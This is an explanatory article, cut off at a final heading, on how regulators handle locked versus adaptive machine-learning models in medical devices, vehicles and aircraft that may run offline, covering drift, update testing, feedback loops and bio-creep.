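# Regulating locked and adaptive algorithms in medical devices, vehicles and aircraft that run offline

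## How safety-critical devices are approved, and why changing software is a problem

Medical devices, road vehicles and aircraft can injure or kill people when they fail, so governments control which designs manufacturers may put into service. A growing number of these products contain software produced by machine learning, in which a computer derives the software's behaviour from example data supplied by engineers, who do not write the rules by hand. Hospitals use such software to rank patients by risk and to read mammograms. Carmakers use it to recognise pedestrians, and avionics developers are working on systems that detect other aircraft in camera images. Manufacturers can replace this software after approval, and some designs allow it to alter itself in use. Regulators in each sector have had to decide which of these changes to allow, and the decision is harder for equipment that has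 no network link through which its maker could observe or correct it.

### Three routes to approval

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices reach the market without prior review. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three main routes for the others. In the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the comparison covers technological characteristics, performance testing where needed, and intended use, which is the purpose for which the manufacturer offers the device and the regulator assesses it. The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. High-risk devices,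 including those that sustain life, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison with another device.

European countries and many others approve vehicles through a procedure called type approval, under a 1958 treaty whose latest revision is United Nations (2016). A national authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks a type of vehicle or part against a particular UN Regulation and declares that it conforms. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells is "identical with the approved product". Other countries that apply the same Regulation must accept the approval without further testing. Before granting approval, the authority must be satisfied that the manufacturer can keep production in line with the approved type. If vehicles later fail to meet the technical requirements and the manufacturer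 does not fix the problem, normally within three months, the authority must withdraw the approval temporarily or permanently. UN Regulations deal mainly with systems and components, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's guide *UNECE Type Approval*, so one car usually carries many separate approvals.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and its *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Early on, the FAA decides which rules the design must meet, and the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each. Ground and flight tests follow. At the end, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the manufacturer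 to submit drawings, specifications, test reports and computations. The FAA must find that the design meets the requirements and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

### One design, many copies

All of these routes rest on the assumption that evidence about one fixed design covers every later copy. The wording is plainest in aviation, where under the FAA's *Production Certificates* a manufacturer may build "duplicate products" and obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". The UN treaty uses the word "identical". The assumption is implicit in medicine, where the FDA reviews the evidence for a device once and good manufacturing practice then governs how the company makes each unit.

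Any change to the design therefore puts the evidence in doubt. The textbook *Airworthiness* says the approved type design "freezes" the product's configuration and production methods, so every deviation is a change that needs approval. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and major otherwise. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

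This grading works only if someone can tell how far a change's effects extend. An engineer who thickens a bracket can calculate its new weight and strength. Copies of a program are exact, unlike copies of a metal part, but a manufacturer can also change the software on units it has already sold, across a whole fleet and within hours if the units are online. The approval evidence then describes a version that nobody is running. With conventionally written programs, engineers can at least read the altered lines and work out which functions depend on them, a process that the avionics software standard DO-178C formalizes, but much of this analysis isn't possible for a learned model.

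### Why a small change to a learned model is hard to check

The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, defines a machine learning model as a program that a training algorithm has produced, and that receives input data and outputs a prediction or decision. Mathematically it is a formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. A very simple model for ranking emergency patients might be:

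score = w₁ × age + w₂ × heart rate + w₃ × temperature + b

Here w₁, w₂, w₃ and b are the parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the formula on past cases with known outcomes, measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Inference applies the trained formula to a new patient's data to produce a score. A locked model's parameters stay fixed during use, while an adaptive model's parameters keep changing. Neural networks chain together many such formulas and can have billions of parameters, few of which correspond to any rule an engineer could read.

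A model applies the same parameters to different inputs, so an adjustment that helps with some cases also affects others. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate an update to a model that predicted hospital admission. The update added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have. For comparison, they retrained a model on the old inputs alone. Each version flagged the 20% of visits it scored as most likely to end in admission. The updated model caught more of the admitted patients overall, but among those without laboratory results it caught only 4.2%, against 18.8% for the retrained model. Records from a second hospital gave similar results (4.9% against 22.6%).

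Part of the reason is competition, since patients with laboratory results could now score higher and take up places on the list. The other part is that training sets the weights on old and new inputs together. If a blood test carries some of the same signal as heart rate, the weight on heart rate may fall, and the model then applies that lower weight to people who have had no blood test. In a linear model like the one above, the laboratory terms cancel out when two patients i and j both lack the new data, so their order depends only on the sign of **w** · (**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ), where **x** is a patient's original measurements and **w** is the weights on them. If an update to such a model reverses the two patients, re-estimated weights are the only possible cause. Adding an input is admittedly a large change, and Siddappa and colleagues found that separate alert thresholds for patients with and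 without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss. But a hospital would have to check results for patients without laboratory data separately to know that it needed those thresholds.

Individual results can change even when nobody intends it. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022) reports that training the same model on the same health records several times gave significantly different results for individual patients, while overall performance held steady. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) explains that separate training runs can produce very different parameters with about the same average error, but with the errors on different cases. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a "negative flip", and the rate of such flips is often of the same order as the gain in accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal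 Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips across five upgrades of openly available language models. On one set of short programming tasks, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. These upgrades were complete new versions, which differ from their predecessors far more than a minor correction would.

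The number of parameters altered in a model is not a reliable guide to whether a change is minor. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of individually chosen parameters to zero in language models with a billion or more. In five models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. In one of them, OLMo-7B, it rose from about 10 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. An evaluator relying on that test would have seen a moderate decline in a model that could barely predict text any more. No manufacturer would make such a change on purpose, and the effect depended on which parameters were chosen. The researchers picked these because earlier work had identified them as critical, and when they picked parameters in five other models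 by size alone, zeroing them had no measurable effect.

A favourable test of a new version before release is weaker evidence than it appears, because developers commonly try many candidate updates and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, meaning data held back from training. The best of many noisy scores is on average too high. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked updates accepted this way against further data that had not been used to choose them. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced, or were worse. Most of these updates had shown only small gains. Where the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of updates brought no real improvement, compared with at most 4% where it was above two points. A stricter rule judged each candidate on data that had not been used to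 select it, and required the gain to exceed a margin after allowing for chance. This cut the overall share of accepted updates that brought no improvement to 1.7% or less. Tests can therefore provide good evidence about an update, but anyone relying on them needs to know how the developer chose the update as well as how it scored.

### Drift

A manufacturer that never updates its model avoids these problems, but the model is still subject to drift, a change over time in the data or conditions it meets that can lower its performance. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes in medicine, including changes in the patient population, its environment and its behaviour.

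A mammography model may need adjusting when it is used on new data or equipment. Google's system had performed well on 115,973 archived mammograms from British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that live cases at 12 sites differed enough from the archived data that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold at which the system flags a case. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a test of one algorithm on images from three makes of machine, in which setting a separate threshold for each make cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Such a difference between machines becomes drift when a clinic replaces its scanner, because the model's input images then change over time. Both studies used new thresholds to correct the problem, but a new threshold changes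 how the device behaves and so raises the problem of approval again.

### Devices without a link

Noticing drift takes data from the field, and correcting it takes a way to deliver new software. A disconnected device may offer neither. The term covers any device that must work safely with no network link, and that reports to its maker or receives updates rarely or never. In practice there are three situations:

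- **Never connected.** A basic home blood-pressure monitor has no radio and no network port. Its owner will normally use the software it came with until the device goes in the bin.
- **Connected only at servicing.** In many light aircraft, a technician loads new software for the cockpit displays from a memory card while the aircraft is in the workshop. Between visits the manufacturer hears of a fault only if a pilot or mechanic reports it.
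- **Usually connected, but required to work without a link.** A recent car may download updates over the mobile network, yet its automatic emergency braking has to work in a tunnel. Such a car goes without reports and updates only while the outage lasts, but it must be safe throughout.

Regulators in all three sectors have rules for software changes. The FDA can authorise a list of future modifications together with the device, and under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) the manufacturer then needs no new submission for each one. For vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 relies on audits of the manufacturer's own update process, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. The 1958 treaty also mentions countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles with no prior official check, and authorities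 may only sample products already on the market. These arrangements differ in whom regulators trust and when, but each has to specify what a regulator must know about a change before it takes effect and who may vouch for it.

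## What "locked" and "adaptive" mean

Discussions of how to regulate changing models usually start with the words "locked" and "adaptive". *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 FDA discussion paper, treats them as two ends of a spectrum and reports that the AI devices the agency had authorised by then were typically locked. But a device can change in several ways at once, which a single spectrum does not capture, and two people may disagree about whether it is locked because they have different changes in mind.

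A short formula separates the possibilities. Suppose a device computes a score and raises an alert when the score is high enough:

score = f(x; θ, s), with an alert if score ≥ t

Here x is the current input, such as an image, θ is the set of learned parameters, s is anything the device has stored from earlier use, and t is the alert threshold. A change to θ, s or t can alter what the device does with the same x. Whether a model is locked depends only on θ. The model does not become adaptive if s or t changes in use, or if the manufacturer installs a new θ.

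### Four questions about a change

A full description of a change has to answer four questions:

- What changes? It may be the learned parameters, a threshold or other setting, stored data about a user or site, or working memory, meaning values that the device holds only while it carries out a task.
- Who starts the change? In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA calls a change automatic if software implements it, and manual if it involves steps that need human input, review or a decision.
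- Where does it apply? A global change is the same on every device on the market. A local change differs between sites, patients or single devices.
- Does anyone test it before it takes effect?

The second question is whether a change goes into service automatically or manually. If a device worked out new parameters all day but waited for a nurse to accept them, the change would be manual. This question is separate from who supervises the device at work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, Cobbaert points out that a model may change continuously with nobody checking what it learns, while a person is still ready to override it or trigger an emergency stop.

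The source of the data also does not determine where a change applies. In federated learning, a central server sends one model to several hospitals, each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, and the server averages the parameters into a new model for all of them. The patient records never leave the hospitals, but the change is global because every site receives the same parameters. It would be local in Cobbaert's sense only if the hospitals kept different versions of the model.

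The fourth question depends partly on the other three. If a change is global, the manufacturer can test one version before anybody uses it. If a thousand devices each change differently, somebody would need to run a thousand tests, many of them on a single patient's data. Automatic changes can still be tested, since the FDA's 2019 paper allows for fully automated validation, but a change that takes effect with every new measurement leaves little time for a test.

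### Behaviour or mechanism

Under the FDA's 2019 definition, an algorithm is locked if it always gives identical results for identical inputs and using it does not alter it. The agency's examples of locked algorithms are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after a change. The FDA divides that process into a learning stage, when the algorithm derives a change, for instance from new cases in its training database, and an updating stage, when the new version goes into service.

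This description fits both a device that learns at the bedside and a model that engineers retrain at head office and then ship to customers. The FDA also accepts that manufacturers may update locked algorithms manually, so updates alone don't distinguish adaptive algorithms from locked ones.

Later FDA documents have not settled the point. The FDA's educational glossary of digital health terms, which does not set policy, describes a locked model as one whose "parameters or configuration cannot be updated". Read literally, that would exclude almost any product with a settings menu. The glossary also lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning, in which a model takes in new data over time while retaining what it learned before. In the December 2024 version of its change control guidance, the FDA instead bases the term "locked" on how often a device is modified, calling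 a device "primarily 'locked'" if its maker modifies it once a year or less. The FDA also equates automatic changes with "continuous learning" in that guidance, although software could install a change by itself once a year.

Aviation writers tend to define the distinction by mechanism. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes a neural network whose weights (its parameters) are frozen after training in development from one that undergoes online learning, in which the weights keep changing in operation. Training before operation is usually called offline learning. The paper's proposal for certifying learned software covers only frozen networks, because online learning would add "another layer of substantial complexity".

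The aviation definition is easier to apply because an inspector can compare a device's stored parameters with the approved file, bit by bit, but cannot feed the device every possible input twice. However, the definition covers only the parameters θ, so a device with frozen weights may still behave differently from one month to the next if its settings or stored data change.

In avionics, DO-178C has a separate category for files, such as configuration tables and databases, that influence what a program does without altering its executable code. A developer who uses such files must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues considered putting a network's weights in a file of this kind but rejected the idea, because checking every effect is practical for a small set of simple values and impossible for a large network. The difference between changing a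 setting and changing a network's weights therefore affects whether a developer can verify the result, as well as whether the system is called locked or adaptive.

### Three ways to divide control

Cobbaert sorts medical devices by who controls the learning. In the simplest scenario, the manufacturer controls it and releases a locked model. The manufacturer may keep training its own copy on data from the field, but customers' devices change only when it issues an update. Cobbaert's example is software that screens airport travellers for tuberculosis. Users may still adjust its "working point", which sets the balance between catching more sick people and flagging fewer healthy ones.

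In the second scenario, the device learns while in use. A program calculates medication doses for someone with Parkinson's disease and is designed to reduce tremor while limiting side effects. As the disease progresses over months and years, the program automatically updates its model within limits the manufacturer set before sale, without anyone approving each change. The patient can also adjust the device manually, for example by choosing a lower dose and accepting more tremor on a day when they need to think clearly. This adjustment changes a setting but not the learned parameters.

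In the third scenario, the manufacturer trains a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gives it to a hospital. Later the hospital begins recording two more blood measurements, procalcitonin and IL-6. The manufacturer has already shown that both work as inputs and has written a protocol for adding them, so the hospital can train its copy on them. A clinician or service engineer then decides whether to use the new version, and can return to an earlier version or to the factory default. The model is adaptive because its parameters change without a release from the manufacturer, but the version in use stays fixed between these decisions.

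In these terms, the first scenario is global and manual, the second local and automatic, and the third local and manual. The fourth combination, global and automatic, is also possible, since a manufacturer's server could retrain a model and send it to every customer without anyone checking it. Cobbaert also mentions real-time synchronisation between the manufacturer's model and the copies in use.

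All three scenarios assume that the user stays within the manufacturer's limits, which can be easy to exceed. Cobbaert describes software that reads the curves produced by PCR tests on plant, animal or human samples. A laboratory keeps training it until it is especially good at reading curves from a test for the COVID-19 virus, then offers it for that purpose. Although the device has not got worse, the claim is now more specific, and users would expect higher performance than the original evidence supports. Cobbaert therefore treats the change as significant and gives the laboratory the legal duties of a manufacturer.

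### Four hard cases

Suppose a blood-pressure monitor recalibrates itself every morning by opening its sensor to the air, when the reading should be zero. If it reads 3 mmHg, the monitor subtracts 3 from every later measurement. The same voltage from the sensor now produces a different number on the screen, so under the FDA's 2019 wording the monitor is not locked. But it hasn't learned anything from examples, because an engineer wrote the formula. If "input" means the patient's actual blood pressure instead of the sensor's voltage, recalibration keeps the output for a given input the same as the sensor ages. Cobbaert notes that hospital CT scanners also have regular calibration cycles, which reconfigure the software to compensate for wear. The approval evidence still applies to such a device as long as the manufacturer tested the correction formula and the correction stays within the tested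 range, whereas a correction of 40 mmHg in the monitor would probably mean that the sensor is broken.

Suppose a hospital lowers a detector's alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. A scan that scores 0.42 would now trigger an alert, though its score would be unchanged. Cobbaert would still call the model locked, but it would not be locked under the FDA's glossary, because the hospital has updated the configuration.

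Changing the threshold can have a large effect on patients. In an invented but plausible example, 10 of 10,000 travellers have tuberculosis. At the factory threshold, the software catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, so it finds 8 cases and raises about 500 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 15%, so it finds 9 cases and raises about 1,500 false alarms. Evidence about how well the scores separate sick from healthy people still holds at the new threshold, but the main accuracy figures on the label no longer hold unless the manufacturer reported results for the whole range that users can select. The British mammography trial, where researchers had to reset the threshold on live cases, suggests that even the factory setting may not suit a given site.

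**A model that its maker retrains every week** gives the same score for the same image from Monday to Sunday, and possibly a different one the following Monday. The device is locked by the aviation definition, because no weights change in operation. But it also matches the FDA's account of learning followed by updating, and it changes too often to be called "primarily 'locked'". The original evidence covers only the first version. After a year there are 52 more, and each needs its own evidence, because retraining can reverse results for individual patients even when average accuracy holds steady. The manufacturer can at least produce that evidence, because it has each new version before any customer does.

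**A language model with saved notes.** An assistant on a tablet for people who live alone might save what its owner says in a file and add the file's contents to any text the model receives. If the owner mentions in March that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks in June whether ibuprofen is safe, the answer should include a warning about bleeding. A tablet with an empty file might leave that warning out, even though the model's parameters are the same in both cases and have not changed since purchase.

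Whether the same input gives the same output depends on what counts as the input. The question alone does not determine the assistant's answer, but the question and the notes together may. *Algorithms as medical devices* (Ordish, Murfet and Hall, 2019) distinguishes running a model on new data from retraining it on that data. Its example is a weather model that uses today's weather to predict tomorrow's. The data change daily, but the model doesn't. By that reasoning, the assistant is locked.

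The comparison is only partly useful for evidence. A weather model receives a fixed list of measurements with known ranges, which testers can sample, but the assistant's notes are free text that the model may have written itself. If the owner stops taking warfarin in May and nobody corrects the file, the assistant's answers will rely on an outdated fact until someone notices. Tests with an empty file therefore show only how the assistant behaves when it is new. As the notes accumulate, the test results become less informative unless the manufacturer also tested the assistant with long and partly wrong files.

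### Determinism and frequency

A locked algorithm can still be non-deterministic. An algorithm is deterministic if the same input, parameters, settings and stored data always give the same output. Many language models may answer the same question differently even with every parameter frozen, because the software around them picks each next word at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A developer can remove this randomness by having the software always pick the most probable word, but this does not change whether the model is locked. Cobbaert lists non-deterministic algorithms as an exception to the rule that locked AI repeats its results.

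An adaptive model, for its part, can be fully deterministic. Suppose a heart monitor learns a patient's normal pulse by the rule

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × latest pulse

If the baseline is 70 and the reading is 80, the new baseline is 71. Two monitors that start at 70 and receive the same readings in the same order will always have the same baseline. Investigators could reconstruct what such a device did on a particular day if they had its starting state and a complete record of its inputs. For a locked model that makes random choices, they would also need a record of those choices.

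How often a model changes does not determine whether it is locked or adaptive. A model that its maker retrains weekly is locked, while a sepsis model that a hospital adjusts once in three years is adaptive. Gilbert (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, discusses a static model, the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developers built it on records of 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of American hospitals came to use it. Outside researchers later found that it was poor at identifying the onset of sepsis. Gilbert argues that even a static system like this one should receive periodic updates based on monitoring in real use.

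How often a model learns still matters to a regulator, because it limits how much checking can happen between learning and use. Gilbert expects existing rules to cause minor problems for models that their makers retrain occasionally, and major ones for models that learn in real time or close to it. Ordish and colleagues similarly distinguish retraining periodically in batches from retraining incrementally, after each new case. They warn that neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network abruptly loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. After a batch, testers can check the retrained model for such losses before anyone relies on it. If a manufacturer shortened its weekly cycle to an hour and then to a second, its model would still be called locked, but there would be little chance to do the testing that makes a locked model easier to approve.

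In the table, the model is locked in the first four rows and adaptive in the last two.

| Device | What changes | Who starts it | Where | Tested before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-calibrating sensor | A correction value | Automatic | Local | The formula is; each correction is not |
| Detector with hospital-set threshold | A setting | Manual | Local | Only if the maker or hospital has tried that value |
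| Model retrained weekly by its maker | Learned parameters | Manual, or automatic if no one reviews the release | Global | It can be, one version at a time |
| Language model that keeps notes | Stored user data | Usually automatic | Local | Normally not |
| Parkinson's dosing model | Learned parameters | Automatic | Local | The limits are; single steps at most by software |
| Sepsis model retrained by a hospital | Learned parameters | Manual | Local | Yes, if the hospital follows the maker's protocol |

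## Is a frozen model safer than one that keeps learning?

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices containing machine learning by June 2026, and according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising such devices after sale, the models in them generally stay locked once they reach the market. A regulator that has found a model safe and effective must choose whether to authorise only the version it examined or also permit the model to learn and adapt to new conditions. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) calls this choice the "update problem". Regulators rarely face it with drugs or ordinary medical devices.

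### The argument for locking

The case for freezing a model is that evidence applies only to the version tested, as all the approval routes assume, and that an untested change may do harm. Even one that looks routine can do a lot. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) describe an AI agent that tests hypotheses and should report a non-existent effect at most 10% of the time. On one benchmark its error rate was about 8%, but it rose to 78% when researchers replaced the agent's language model with another from the same company.

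No change should take effect without a test, but this does not require freezing the model. A manufacturer could retrain its model every week if it tested each version, and a device could learn overnight if it ran a sound test on the result before morning. The argument does count against a device like the Parkinson's dosing program, whose parameters change between tests, unless its maker has tested the full range of values they can take.

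### The argument against locking

A test result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and the conditions a model meets in use gradually change. A frozen model cannot adjust to these changes, so its performance may fall while its approval remains valid. Locking a model therefore creates a risk that tends to grow with the time since the last test.

Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks. One is covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, such as when a clinic starts to see older patients. Another is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when a new treatment makes a once-alarming blood value less dangerous. They also worry about unstable models, which may treat similar patients differently. They want regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and risk assessment,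 and to put less weight on plans for future changes.

Monitoring can detect drift that nobody foresaw, but it requires data, and a disconnected device may supply none. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events has no way to record a covariate shift. Its example is a blood glucose system trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. The system's performance might decline gradually without causing any single event that counts as adverse.

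### How much frozen models lose

Researchers measure the discrimination and calibration of a model that predicts risk. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is AUROC (often shortened to AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome.

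Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered their parameters or alert thresholds. AUROC was lower after the first six months of use than in validation for all four models:

- from 0.82 to 0.78 for a model that predicts transfer to intensive care,
- from 0.80 to 0.75 for a sepsis model,
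- from 0.84 to 0.82 for a model that supports diagnosis from laboratory data,
- from 0.86 to 0.79 for a model that predicts outcomes from scans.

Calibration generally worsened before AUROC did. The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For the intensive care model, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

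Loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics. If the data problems caused the loss, repairing the data feed might help more than retraining. But these are only associations, found in four systems at one organisation, and Kopanitsa left out models that were retrained, so the study cannot show whether updated models would have done better.

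Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. They kept one copy frozen and retrained others every quarter or every half-year on all earlier data. The frozen model ranked patients well throughout, with an average AUROC of 0.875 against about 0.89 for the retrained ones. However, its forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.4, against 4.0 with half-yearly retraining and 4.5 with quarterly retraining. It also wrongly predicted admission for about 9% of the patients who went home, twice the rate of the model retrained every half-year.

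Retraining slowed the decline but did not stop it, since the bed error grew over the six years for all three. The researchers found no reliable difference between quarterly and half-yearly retraining. Their results support updating the model, but not doing so continuously.

Performance losses can be larger over longer periods. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared older models of suicide risk with models trained in the same year as the test data. Models trained on pooled historical records lost 5.1% of their AUC after two years and 12.1% after eight. Models trained with two other methods lost more than 17% over eight years.

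Some models degrade much less over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested ten models on Hong Kong intensive care patients from 2018, each trained on a different year from 2008 to 2017. The oldest model had an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the newest, and the model trained on 2013 data did best. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so these figures do not show whether the predicted risks of death were still accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, describes degradation as a potential risk but not inevitable. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but cautions that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

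### Updates that forget

An update can also make a model worse, for example by erasing what it learned before. Bilionis and colleagues compared ways of updating a model that predicted weeks of severe high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes, using records divided into six batches by date. Retraining on all past batches gave an average AUC of about 0.65, against 0.61 for a model that never changed. Retraining on only the latest batch gave no improvement over the unchanged model, and performance fluctuated more. Retraining on a random sample from all past batches, no larger than an average batch, gave 0.64, so the benefit came mostly from the variety of periods in the training data rather than the amount of data.

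This matters for a device that learns from its own recent measurements and cannot store old ones, because it updates much like the latest-batch method. Up to 7% of predictions also flipped between consecutive versions, and predictions were less stable for girls, older children and children from poorer households.

Measuring forgetting is difficult when the test data change along with the model. If a score rises from 80% to 83%, the model may have improved or the new test cases may be easier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA scientists, proposes three measurements to separate these effects. Learning is the model's improvement on current data, potential is the shift in performance caused by the change of dataset, and retention is how much earlier knowledge survives the update. In the paper's simulations, models learned and retained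 steadily when the patient population changed gradually. When it changed quickly, models traded off adapting to the new patients against keeping what they had learned from the old ones. A frozen model is also likely to need an update most when the patient population changes suddenly.

### Updates that learn from their own effects

A model's predictions can change the data used to train its replacement. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of septic shock. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk, and 100 patients develop shock instead of 200. A new model trained on these records learns that such patients have a 10% risk. If the hospital switches to the new model and doctors do not treat patients at 10% risk, 200 of every 1,000 such patients will again develop shock. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this mechanism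 in general terms and notes that withdrawing the old model or replacing it with the new one biases the new predictions.

An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. If the manufacturer checked the new model on other records from the same period, its 10% predictions would look well calibrated, because those patients had received treatment too. The rule against untested changes therefore protects patients only if the test data can reveal such errors. To measure the untreated risk directly, a hospital would have to withhold the score for some patients, which is hard to justify once doctors believe the score helps.

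Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions (summarised in HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*). They set a mortality model to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%. Specificity also fell by between 8% and 15% when developers created a mortality model after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury. Freezing each model would not prevent this second effect, because one product's advice can distort another product's training data. In a real hospital, the size of either effect depends on how often doctors act on the scores and how well the treatment works.

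Developers have already had to deal with this. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that while developers were preparing version 4 of a tool called SPARRA, family doctors in Scotland could already see version 3's scores and might act on them.

Feedback also makes it harder to tell whether a frozen model has decayed, because doctors act on its predictions and change the outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that worse discrimination between high-risk and low-risk patients after deployment can be a sign of benefit, and that a model that stays accurate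 may be doing harm. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, the lack of treatment may cause that outcome and make the prediction appear correct.

Some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured could therefore be due to successful treatment, since ward staff used the intensive care and sepsis models to decide which patients needed attention. The bed forecasts are stronger evidence of drift because Williams and colleagues ran their model on past records, so no doctor could have acted on its predictions.

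### Bio-creep

Performance can decline even if a manufacturer tests every update on good data, because most tests permit a small loss. Regulators may accept a new drug if a noninferiority trial shows that it is worse than an existing one by at most a set margin. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, the permitted losses can add up, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same could happen with software, which is much easier to change than a drug.

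Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and each update may be up to 2 points worse than its predecessor. Ten updates at the limit bring sensitivity down to

90% − 10 × 2% = 70%

although every one of them met the rule. If each update must instead stay within 2 points of the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 88% however many updates follow, assuming that the tests measure it exactly.

Feng and colleagues simulated a series of proposed updates to a model that sorts patients into two groups. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them. In one set of 50 runs, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures swapped at each update. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but two in a row made the model worse on both measures. In another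 set of runs, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in service at the end of each simulation.

| What each update had to match | Proposals slowly worsen | Proposals improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model stayed frozen | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
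| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version allowed bio-creep when proposed updates slowly worsened. Comparing each update with the original prevented bio-creep but did badly when the quality of proposals fluctuated, because once the model in service was about 10 points better than the original, an update could lose most of that gain and still pass. Comparing each update with every approved version worked in both cases because it protected the original performance as well as later gains.

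The stricter policy made patients wait longer for better models. In a simulation where every proposal was a real improvement of 4 points, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 75.3% under the stricter policy, 77.1% when proposals were compared only with the last version, and 79.0% when every proposal went straight into service.

These results mostly assume that the patient population stays the same. In one further simulation, the proposed models were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The strict policy approved some of them, and average sensitivity under that policy was 68.7%, against 71.2% for a model that never changed. Feng and colleagues built this case to be difficult, but it shows that a tested update can be worse than no update when conditions change rapidly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates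 in between.

### The risk of running many tests

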